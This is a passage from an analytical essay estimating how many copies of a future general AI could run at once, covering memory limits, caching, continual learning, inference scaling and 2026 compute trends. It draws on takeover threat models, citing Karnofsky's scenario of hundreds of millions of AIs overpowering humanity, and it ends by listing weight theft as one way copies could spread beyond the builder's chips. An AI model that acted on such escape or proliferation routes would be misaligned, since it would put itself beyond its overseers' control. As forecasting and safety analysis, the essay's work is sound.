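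LLMs also help with AI research much more than Byrnes expected. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.1 to 2.9 times), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI help. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

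Part of the forecast could still be right. Byrnes's test for general AI was whether a system could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and no LLM has done that. LLMs also still learn from far more text than a person does. But the results of 2026 make it more likely that the first general AI will be an LLM, and so that many copies of it could run on the hardware that trained it.

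LLMs working as researchers might find a brain-like algorithm, and the companies with the most LLM researchers also have the most chips. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and thought it unlikely.

### Failed experiments also need hardware

The training-to-running ratio counts only the final training run. Before that, a developer has to find out what works, and most attempts fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of models it released.

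Suppose a company's final run takes 20 copy-years of compute, and its experiments take 50 times as much, or 1,000 copy-years, spread over two years. The experiments require enough hardware to run 500 copies. Using all of this hardware, the company can finish the final run in about 15 days and then run 500 copies. A company with hardware for only five copies would need 200 years to do the same experiments.

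Whether a small builder could succeed at all therefore depends heavily on how much experimenting is needed. Byrnes expects only one or two full runs because he believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from tests on smaller models. He also thinks a developer could often rescue a flawed run instead of starting again. But some faults in a brain-like AI might appear only after years of simulated childhood, so a short test would miss them.

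Training might also give uneven results, as childhood does. If a builder wanted an AI as able as the best person in 1,000, it might have to train 1,000 learners and keep one. Training them all in 100 days would take enough hardware to run 73,000 copies of the best learner. If every run gave nearly the same result, as LLM training usually does, the builder could train just one.

Large experiments let a developer run more copies only if it still has the chips afterward. A developer that rented chips for a month and then returned them might have only a few left when training ended. A group that ran many small experiments one after another on the same ten chips might also have only a few.

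How much hardware the research needs is still uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI research. He adds that shortages could still slow it later, and that some improvements may only be possible at larger scales. If brain-efficient training is one of them, whoever discovers it will already have a large cluster and could run many copies of the resulting AI.

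## Memory, shared weights and copies that keep learning

The formula N = C / (T × R) accounts only for arithmetic speed. But a chip also has to fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply by them, and fetching is often slower than multiplying. A cluster with enough arithmetic capacity for a million copies may therefore be unable to run that many.

### One generation step

Nvidia's current data-centre chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. It can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from that memory and perform 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If it runs Llama 3 70B with each weight stored in one byte, the 70 billion weights take up 70 GB.

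To generate one token for one copy, the chip has to read all 70 GB, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. The calculations take only 0.008 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, which means generating the next token for many copies in the same step. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every copy in the batch. It can fetch and calculate at the same time, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

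| Copies in the batch | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 ms | 0.008 ms | 270 |
| 100 | 3.6 ms | 0.8 ms | 27,000 |
| 456 | 3.6 ms | 3.6 ms | 125,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 ms | 8 ms | 125,000 |

Adding another copy requires almost nothing extra until about 456 copies are running. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that this threshold is about 295 copies on the older H100 with weights stored in 16 bits.

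One Rubin chip could run 12,500 copies at ten tokens per second each if it processed them in large batches, as the formula assumes, but only 27 if it processed one copy at a time.

Batching also makes running only a few copies disproportionately expensive. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, which needs at least 20 H100s just to store them. Someone who wanted only five copies would still need all 20 chips, and could run many more copies on them for little extra cost.

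Memory speed mostly doesn't limit training, because the text already exists and the network can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the weights. A model that is writing has to finish one token before it can start the next. Chips typically reach about 30% of their peak arithmetic speed in training. According to Epoch AI, chips running a model reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic is the limit, and about 30% of their peak memory speed when memory is the limit.

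Operators have found ways to use a chip's idle arithmetic capacity. While the chip generates text for some users, it can process the prompts of others. A small "draft" model can also guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this second method makes generation about three times as fast when memory is the limit, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once time spent reading prompts is included.

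### What each copy needs for itself

An LLM stores some numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read or written, and consults them when it generates later tokens. This store is the key-value cache, the copy's working memory of the conversation. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Singh gives its size as:

Bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

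Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores its own key and value, which are 128 two-byte numbers each. That makes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

Copies can share weights, but they generally can't share caches because each copy has read and written different text. With Llama's weights loaded, a Rubin chip has 218 GB of memory left.

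| Text in each copy's working memory | Cache per copy | Copies that fit on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 83 |
| 25,000 tokens | 8.2 GB | 26 |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 5 |
| 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 0 |

The chip could have done enough arithmetic for 12,500. Older chips have even less room. In an example from *FlashAccel* (2026), a model's weights take up 64 GB of an 80 GB chip, and the rest holds only eight conversations of about 8,000 tokens.

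Caches take up memory and also slow the chip down, because it has to read all of them at every step. For a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and long texts, *HiKV* (2026) puts the cache's share of memory traffic at around 20% with one conversation and over 90% with 64.

At a human pace, though, a chip usually runs out of memory capacity before memory speed. Even at 30% of its peak memory speed, a Rubin chip can read everything it holds 20 times per second, so the copies that fit could each generate 20 tokens per second. If ten tokens per second were enough, an operator could roughly double the number of copies by having them take turns and storing the caches of waiting copies in the attached processor's slower memory.

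Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI modelled on the brain, estimates that a person's thinking in a working week amounts to roughly a million tokens. A copy of Llama 3 70B that kept a week of work in its cache, which serves as its working memory, would need more than one Rubin chip to itself.

Developers are making caches much smaller. At a million tokens, the cache of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is about 2% of the size it would be in a common older design. Llama 3 70B uses that older design, so a similar reduction would shrink its million-token cache from 328 GB to 6.6 GB, and 33 copies would fit on the chip. A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shares one cache among several layers and stores each number in four bits. Copies that start from the same instructions and documents can also share the part of the cache that covers them, without affecting their output.

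Kimi served medium-length texts at a fifth of the speed the formula predicted. Its cache is about a ninth the size of Llama's per token, which helps explain why the speed wasn't far lower. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that Arcee's 2,048 chips could run roughly 100,000 copies, compared with the earlier estimate of 30,000, if each copy kept 128,000 tokens in its cache instead of processing them again for every request.

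### Cannell's ten million chips

Cannell made the memory argument in a comment on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the post that estimated more than a million copies of Llama 3 70B. He thinks a general AI may well need as many parameters as the brain has synapses, about 100 trillion. At one byte each, the weights would take up 100 terabytes (TB), or 100,000 GB. If each copy also needed private memory 1% as large as the weights:

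Private memory per copy = 1% × 100 TB = 1 TB

Private memory for a million copies = 1 million TB

An H100 has 0.08 TB of memory, so the million copies would need 12.5 million H100s, which Cannell rounds to ten million. They would need about 3.5 million Rubin chips.

One reply was that a bigger model also needs a bigger training cluster, so the cluster might still run about a million copies. Cannell answered that this doesn't follow for transformers. A developer can fully use a chip's arithmetic in training by processing many tokens of the same text at once, but doing so in generation requires running up to 1,000 copies side by side, each with its own cache.

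He is right about the difference, but it matters less in his own example than it seems. Running one copy of such a model at ten tokens per second takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about seven H100s at 30% utilisation. The copy's private memory takes up 12.5 H100s, so memory roughly halves the number of copies that can run. Even without that limit, a million copies would have needed almost seven million chips for computation alone.

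The training cluster would also be far larger than ten million chips if the developer followed the Chinchilla rule. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters in 100 days would then take about 460 million H100s.

Memory matters much more if the model learns from as little data as a person. About 1,500 H100s could do the arithmetic for 20 years of experience in 100 days. Once the weights were loaded, their combined 117 TB of memory would have room for 17 copies, though they could do the arithmetic for about 220.

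But those 1,500 chips probably couldn't have trained the model. Common training methods store a correction and several other numbers for every weight, which typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For 100 trillion parameters that is 1,600 TB, the memory of 20,000 H100s. Once training ended, the builder could clear most of that memory and fit about 1,500 copies into it, so the reply to Cannell holds up fairly well here.

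These estimates assume that each copy's private memory is 1% of the size of the weights. If it were as large as the weights, as it could be for copies that keep learning, each copy would need 1,250 H100s for its memory but only seven for its arithmetic.

### Copies with weights of their own

A brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes expects would keep learning as it worked. If two copies started the day with identical weights, and one worked on chemistry while the other worked on contract law, their weights would differ slightly by evening. A chip could then no longer fetch one set of weights for both. Each copy would need its own full set in memory, and the first row of the batching table would apply again.

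The memory needed to run copies that keep learning depends on how much each copy has to store. Byrnes has given two limits for an adult brain, first 100 billion bits and later a trillion, or roughly 10 GB and 100 GB. The first comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he guessed that a tenth of the cortex stores roughly as much as an LLM. He put that at 10¹⁰ bits after compression and multiplied by ten. As a check, he noted that a person would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, which seemed to him rather high.

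An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could hold 10 GB of knowledge and read all of it 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for thought at human speed, especially since people seem to have a lot of knowledge they don't use until something reminds them of it, and this makes up most of what they know. With 100 GB of knowledge, one copy would need five cards, unless the unused part could stay in the computer's ordinary memory.

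The small group's ten H100s can do enough arithmetic to run 100 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, and they have 800 GB of memory in total. If every copy had its own weights, the chips could hold 80 copies at the estimate of 10 GB of knowledge per copy, or eight at the estimate of 100 GB.

Those eight copies might do as much work as the 100, since the spare arithmetic capacity could let each one run at about 12 times human speed. However, an H100 can read its whole memory only about 42 times per second. A copy running that fast could therefore go through its knowledge only three or four times per second of its own thinking, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

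The gaming card is also limited by how fast it can read its memory. It has to perform about 80 operations on every byte it fetches to use its full computing speed, but a standard network running a single copy performs only about two. At that rate, a copy that needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 50 cards, even if all its knowledge fitted on one.

Byrnes suggests that the brain may use 1,000 synapses to store one bit because the bit takes part in 1,000 different calculations. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges. A chip could store that knowledge once, fetch it once and apply it to every patch of the image, so a single copy of the AI would get much of the benefit of a batch.

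Cannell thinks the real memory requirement is far larger. According to Byrnes's summary, Cannell expects training a general AI to take about 1,000 GPUs (the chips used in gaming cards and AI data centres) instead of one, because of its memory needs, not its arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses gives a similar estimate, since it would take 100 TB, enough to fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

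Cannell's main argument is that compact storage requires extra arithmetic, so a programmer who compressed the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would need much more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to use it. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores knowledge compactly and still seems to use less arithmetic than the brain. He estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex does comparable work and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses ten times as much arithmetic per thought as GPT-3 uses per pass. The comparison is very loose because it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as one human thought.

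Cannell also doubted that an LLM could hold 100 times as much information about language as a human brain, given that humans are more capable. Byrnes thinks humans are more capable because they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which doesn't depend on how much information they have stored. He lowered his confidence slightly after reading the criticism, and lists a memory requirement of 10 to 100 TB as one way he might be badly wrong.

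His later view that a learner needs spare capacity also supports Cannell's position on copies that keep learning. A developer can remove the spare capacity from a finished copy but not from one that is still learning. A learning copy could therefore need much more memory than the 100 GB its knowledge takes up.

Whether private weights would lower the number of copies the training hardware could run depends on how the builder trained the AI. If 73 learners trained in parallel, with separate weights between merges, the cluster must already have memory for 73 sets. If one learner trained alone at 73 times human speed, the cluster might have memory for only one set. The builder could then run one very fast AI, or several slower copies for as long as they all kept the same weights.

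### Keeping the weights shared

The simplest remedy is to stop most copies from learning, as companies do with LLMs. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that providers update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. This also avoids a problem unrelated to memory. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because every safety review and test result refers to one particular set of weights.

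Copies with frozen weights lose what they worked out once it leaves their working memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia and argues that learning in the weights may arrive sooner than most people assume. Until then, a copy can write notes for itself or its successor. *Learning, Fast and Slow* combines both approaches, putting task-specific lessons into the model's instructions and changing the weights only slowly. On reasoning tasks, this needed as little as a third of the examples used by ordinary reinforcement learning. The weights also stayed closer to the original model, and the model forgot less of what it already knew.

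A copy can also keep the shared weights and add a small private set of its own. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is a table of shared weights and x is the input, the copy calculates:

Output = xW + xAB

A and B are narrow tables that belong to that copy alone. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. With a typical width of 64, A and B together contain 1.28 million, about 1.3% as many. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how one batch can serve many such add-ons. The chip calculates xW for all the copies together, then calculates xAB separately for each copy and adds it to that copy's xW.

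The memory needed is one full set of weights plus one add-on per copy, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out. On the ten H100s, with 100 GB of shared knowledge and add-ons of 1.28 GB:

(800 GB − 100 GB) / 1.28 GB ≈ 550 copies

That compares with eight copies if each has a full set of weights. Arithmetic would again be the tighter limit, at 100 copies, if the copies' working memories fitted into the remaining space. Copies would need extra memory while updating their add-ons, but they could take turns updating.

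Cloud providers already run thousands of specialised add-ons on top of one shared model, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), and software such as *Loquetier* (2025) can train some add-ons while it serves others. But moving add-ons between ordinary memory and the chip is a bottleneck, as *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) explains. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) also reports severe slowdowns when add-ons of different sizes compete for scarce memory.

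It is more doubtful that an add-on of 1% can hold years of learning. Most add-ons today adapt a model to one subject or customer. Training on new material also tends to damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning often covers far less than a person learns in a career. For example, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on just 20 facts, one after another, and tests whether it can still use the earlier ones.

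### Merging what the copies learn

If many copies learn different things, the developer could combine what they learned and send the result back to all of them. One commenter on the compute overhang post doubted that anyone could merge a million separately trained models into one model of the same size that was as good at all million tasks. Another replied that developers already do something similar whenever they train one model on thousands of chips and combine the updates.

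The second commenter proposed a system that trains the weights centrally instead of in each copy. When a copy comes across something new or difficult, which happens once every tens of thousands of tokens, it sends a few kilobytes of text to a central group of a few thousand chips. That group trains continually on what it receives and sends small updates to every copy, so that none is more than a few hours out of date. Because all the copies keep nearly the same weights, batching still works.

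The numbers are plausible. At ten tokens per second, each copy would send something to the central group about once an hour. If a million copies each sent five kilobytes an hour, the group would receive about 350,000 tokens per second. Training Llama 3 70B on each token once as it arrived would take about 500 H100s, or 2% of the cluster that originally trained it.

The first commenter still thought identical copies would do worse than specialists, because a model trained only on DNA sequences should predict DNA better than one of the same size that also had to learn computer code. A builder could keep a few families of specialists and process requests in batches within each family.

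*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) tests a form of merging on 500 public LoRA add-ons. It compresses what they have in common into one shared set, which it updates as new LoRAs arrive, 50 of them in its experiment. Each user then needs only a short list of numbers for combining the shared parts. *Pin Once, Swap Light* argues against this because every new user's data changes the shared set, which quietly changes the model for everybody else. This would be a serious problem for a company with competing customers, but less serious for a builder whose copies all worked on the same project.

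As with the original training, nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI could merge lessons by averaging weights. The builder could instead have one copy learn from the notes and recordings of all the others, then load its weights into all the others each night. On ten H100s, this would take two sets of weights, or 200 GB, instead of 100 sets. But a learner running at ten times human speed could go through only a tenth of what 100 copies had experienced that day, so the builder would have to choose which lessons to keep.

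## How extra computation at run time reduces the number of copies

An LLM that is very expensive to train can still start with few copies if each copy needs a lot of computation to run. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, developers have made models more capable partly by using more computation on each question. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Both methods increase the running compute per copy (R), so the same hardware can run fewer copies.

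### A hundred times the computation, a hundredth of the copies

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord considers a developer that improves a model by using 100 times as much compute to run each task. The training hardware can then do only 1% as many tasks at once. In the formula N = C / (T × R), only R changes, rising by a factor of 100, so the 600,000 copies in the earlier table would fall to 6,000.

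Ord notes that we could instead think of the copies as 100 times slower. A commenter on *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* says that larger LLMs write about 100 tokens per second. If a copy now needs 1,000 tokens per second to keep up with a person, and has to write them one after another, it would work at a tenth of human speed. The hardware could run 60,000 of these copies, which would do as much work as 6,000 at human speed.

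The figure of 1% compares the longer-thinking model with one made equally capable by extra pre-training, and is correct only if that second model needs no more compute per copy than the original. It probably would need more. Ord cites evidence that ten times as much compute at run time helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, so 100 times as much would help about as much as 9 to 100 times as much pre-training. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model with more pre-training would have 3 to 10 times as many parameters, so each copy would need 3 to 10 times as much compute. The same chips could therefore run about 3% to 10% as many copies of the longer-thinking model as of the model with more pre-training.

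But the builder of the bigger model would also have a training cluster 9 to 100 times as large. On launch day, that builder could run 300 to 1,000 times as many copies as the one that relied on longer thinking.

Developers can limit the extra computation to certain tasks. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard maths problem as on a simpler one. If one task in a hundred got 1,000 times the usual amount, the average computation per task would rise 11-fold and the number of copies would fall to about 9% of the original number.

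Ord says the gains from longer thinking also often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra computation. The commenter who gave the speed of 100 tokens per second compares this to a person who has failed to solve a problem in 20 years and probably wouldn't solve it in 40 either.

### What the price of o3 implied

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, applied the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario of several hundred million AIs overpowering humanity. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, he discusses OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, compared with 75% for the average online worker. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle.

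Kidd estimated that the most advanced models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. He thought Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first general AIs were as expensive to run as o3. He became slightly more worried about AIs that are individually far more intelligent than people.

Dividing Karnofsky's figure by 1,000 still leaves 317,000 copy-years, or 1.2 million copies at once after a 100-day training run. That is far fewer than the world's workforce, but more than almost any company employs. The same division would matter much more for an LLM like those in the earlier table, reducing it from 600,000 copies to 600.

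The price of o3 was uncertain. Ord (2025) reported in April that the estimated cost of its low setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and inferred that the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. On either set of prices, the high setting cost 150 times as much as the low one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* gives scores of 76% for the low setting and 88% for the high one, so a builder satisfied with 76% could run 150 times as many copies as one who wanted 88%.

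A commenter replied to Kidd that running a huge number of copies in parallel is also a way of using more computation at run time. If a model makes 1,000 separate attempts at a problem and picks the best answer, the chips are running 1,000 instances of the model, which could be counted as one copy or as 1,000. The right count depends on what a single attempt can do. If one attempt is usually good enough to do a person's job, the builder has 1,000 workers and could give them 1,000 different jobs, but if one attempt usually fails, the builder has only one worker.

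Prices have since fallen sharply. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. For example, in January 2025 o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold.

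If prices fell 13-fold per year, a model that cost 1,000 times more than expected to run would reach the expected cost in about two years and eight months. Prices also reflect chip costs and profit margins, so the computation needed to run a model may not have fallen as fast. Any reduction would come after launch, so the number of copies on launch day depends on how much computation the first general AI needs before anyone has had time to reduce it.

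### Exchanging training for running

Developers can choose, within limits, how much of a model's ability comes from training and how much from computation at run time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a single technique can cut either training or run-time computation by a factor of about ten if the other rises by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it for customers. If using ten times as much computation for training let the model produce the same results with a tenth as much at run time, the company could use 10 zettaFLOP for each, and the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

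Trading running compute for training compute changes both the size of the cluster and the compute each copy needs. Suppose a company uses ten times as much compute for training, and each copy then needs a tenth as much to run. If training takes as long as before, the cluster must be ten times as large, so it can run 100 times as many copies. If the company instead used a tenth of the training compute and each copy needed ten times as much to run, it would start with 1% as many copies.

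The next table takes a model that would otherwise start with 600,000 copies and applies the largest tradeoffs between training and run-time computation that Epoch AI lists. In each case, the builder saves as much training computation as the tradeoff allows and trains for the same length of time on a smaller cluster.

| Technique | Reduction in training compute | Increase in running compute | Copies at once |
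|---|---|---|---|
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 380 |
| Many attempts, when answers are hard to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 2,100 |
| Many attempts, when answers are easy to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | less than one |

In the last row, the whole cluster would run a single copy about 1,700 times slower than a person. These are extreme cases. If a builder kept the larger cluster, the number of copies would fall only in proportion to the increase in compute needed to run each copy.

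Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine whether developers could avoid laws based on training compute by using less compute to train a model and more to run it. They estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For maths and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much running compute reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

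On the first of these estimates, a builder that trained with 1% of the usual compute would start with 6 to 60 copies instead of 600,000. A builder could therefore start with only a handful of copies of an LLM without any breakthrough in how AI learns.

### How a company would divide its computing power

Companies that sell access to their models have a reason not to go that far. If training takes much more compute than running the model, or the reverse, a company can cut the larger amount a lot by adding a little to the smaller one. In the example above, the same results took the least total compute with 10 zettaFLOP for each. Epoch AI's advice to split compute about evenly comes from Ege Erdil, who based it on this tradeoff.

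The split doesn't have to be exactly even. Suppose that ten times as much training saves a factor of 100 in running compute. A company with 300 zettaFLOP, split evenly, could increase training by 26% and cut running by 37%, which would give the same performance for 283 zettaFLOP. The cheapest split in this case is two thirds for training and one third for running. In general, if multiplying training by 10ᵇ lets a company divide running by 10ᵃ, then:

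Share of compute for training = a / (a + b)

One side would get ten times as much as the other only if a were ten times b or a tenth of it. Epoch AI's ranges don't support a ratio that uneven, although the known techniques might stop working before a company reached the ideal split. Before training a model, companies also have to guess how many people will use it.

OpenAI's use of compute seemed to fit the argument when Erdil wrote. The company was generating about 100 billion tokens per day, or 36 trillion per year. A typical model at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion.

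A company that splits its compute evenly between training a model and serving it to customers doesn't necessarily need as many chips for serving as for training, because the two jobs can take different lengths of time. If it trains the model for 100 days and then sells access for 300, serving requires only a third of the training cluster's capacity. On launch day, the serving chips would add only a third of N to the N copies on the training cluster. They would add N only if the company sold access to each model for just as long as it took to train.

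With an even split, the number of copies also depends on the demand a company expects. Customers would use as much compute over the model's lifetime as training did, so the total running time they bought would equal the training-to-running ratio. A company that expected to sell a million copy-years would aim for a ratio of about a million. One that wanted only 20 copy-years of work could save money by training much less and letting each copy think for longer. A company racing to build the first general AI might ignore expected demand and use all the compute it had for training.

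### Train once, deploy many

In another essay, Epoch AI calls the ability to run many copies of one trained model "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

The argument makes two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work. And more training lets each copy do the same work with less compute, at the exchange rate already described. If C is training compute and F is the total compute used to run the model, then:

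Output = constant × F × Cᶜ

The exponent c is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that one extra order of magnitude of training compute saves. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose a company starts with 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ FLOP for running copies. Doubling the running compute doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. Doubling the training compute instead also doubles output, because each copy needs half as much compute to run. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the compute. Human populations get only part of this benefit, because a larger population can do more research that makes everyone more productive, but it can't copy a trained engineer.

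The increasing returns depend on the first assumption. If doubling the number of copies raised output only 1.4 times, doubling both kinds of compute would just double output. The second assumption also has limits. Training compute can usually be traded for run-time compute over only a few orders of magnitude, and no amount of training can reduce the run-time compute for a task to zero.

### What raises the count again

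Distillation can remove some of the extra computation, as the writer Gwern pointed out in reply to Kidd. Each problem a model solves by reasoning at length becomes training data for the next model, which can learn to reach the answer more directly. Gwern suggested that a model that costs 1,000 times too much to run could lead to a better one that costs 100 times too much, then one that costs ten times too much, and eventually one that costs less than the original. A company might not release the expensive version.

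Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used it thousands of times per turn to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

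Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. DeepMind could therefore have used the same chips to run either one player far beyond any human or thousands of professional-level ones. Distillation made professional-level play possible with little computation, but the best play still needed a lot.

Every game of Go has a winner, so the program can learn whether its search worked. Commenters on Kidd's post asked where a model would get this information for a written summary or a proof in ordinary English. Ord thinks repeated distillation might work for LLMs but lists several ways it could fail, such as each round taking too long. Even if it works, the version that needs more computation has to exist first, so a builder that used its general AI immediately would start with fewer copies than one that waited to distil it.

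Reinforcement learning raises the count because, as with Beam, much of the training compute goes into running the model. Suppose a model learns from ten million attempts over 100 days, and each attempt does work that would take a person an hour. The developer needs enough hardware to run at least 4,200 copies throughout training, and that hardware can still run as many afterwards.

If each attempt needs 100 times as much reasoning, it takes 100 times as much compute in both training and use. The developer needs a cluster 100 times as large to finish training on time, and that cluster can still run 4,200 copies. The length of the reasoning cancels out, just as the number of parameters did in pre-training.

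This applies only to reinforcement learning, the part of training in which the model attempts tasks. Pre-training doesn't take more compute when a model reasons for longer, so if pre-training uses most of the compute, the number of copies still falls. Ord mentions reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training for Grok 4.

Better hardware for running models also raises the count. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can run at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. That is 41 times as many, although the GB300's peak arithmetic speed is less than eight times as high. Because agent capacity grew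 more than arithmetic speed, a training cluster built from GB300s should run more copies than an H200 cluster with the same training compute.

### Running capacity and its use in 2026

The same trend appears across the world's chips. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, almost twice as much as their arithmetic speed, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI puts the growth in arithmetic speed at 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic speed could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

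People were also using more computation. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. By October, the value of the AI coding help that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Epoch AI also cites reports that Apple let some engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens per day. With Claude Opus 4.7, that would buy about 5 million output tokens, or 58 per second around the clock. At ten tokens per second per copy, one engineer could run almost six copies continuously. Meta's 85,000 employees used about a million output tokens each per day, enough to run slightly more than one copy per employee.

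Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can build with the memory they expect to ship from 2025 through 2027. These chips could run about 33 to 167 million agents using the most capable models. Working around the clock, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computation. Choosing the most capable models would reduce the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57.

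In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that models become about ten times more efficient to run each year at the same level of ability, while the hardware available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AIs by 25 each year, or let the same number reason 25 times as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to use the gains wherever they help most.

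### Few copies on a large cluster or a small one

A general AI could start with 60 copies either because each copy needs a lot of compute or because training needs very little. The table starts from the trillion-parameter model and changes compute per copy and training compute one at a time, each by a factor of 10,000. It does not account for memory limits and uses an assumed speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100.

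| | Original model | Running takes 10,000 times as much compute | Training takes a ten-thousandth as much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Running compute (R) | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| H100s in the training cluster | 12,000 | 12,000 | about 1 |
| Copies at once (N) | 600,000 | 60 | 60 |
| H100s needed for 600,000 copies | 12,000 | 120 million | 12,000 |

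Both changes give a training-to-running ratio of about 19 copy-years, almost the same as the brain's. But if running the AI takes a lot of computation, only a company with thousands of chips can build it, and doubling the number of copies takes another 12,000 chips. Almost anyone can build an AI that takes little computation to train, and they can double the number of copies by adding one chip.

The company with the compute-intensive AI could still run more copies by reducing the compute each one needs. If that compute fell 13-fold per year, as prices have, its 12,000 chips could run 780 copies after one year and about 10,000 after two.

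## How the population could outgrow the training hardware

*Counting AGIs* estimates the population from the builder's own chips. In a discussion of it, Byrnes argued that copies would be running on most of the world's computing power within months of the first general AI, so for most purposes the number to estimate is how many copies the whole world could run, rather than the training cluster alone.

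### Whose chips to count

Byrnes listed four ways this could happen:

- The weights leak or somebody steals them, and people everywhere start running copies.
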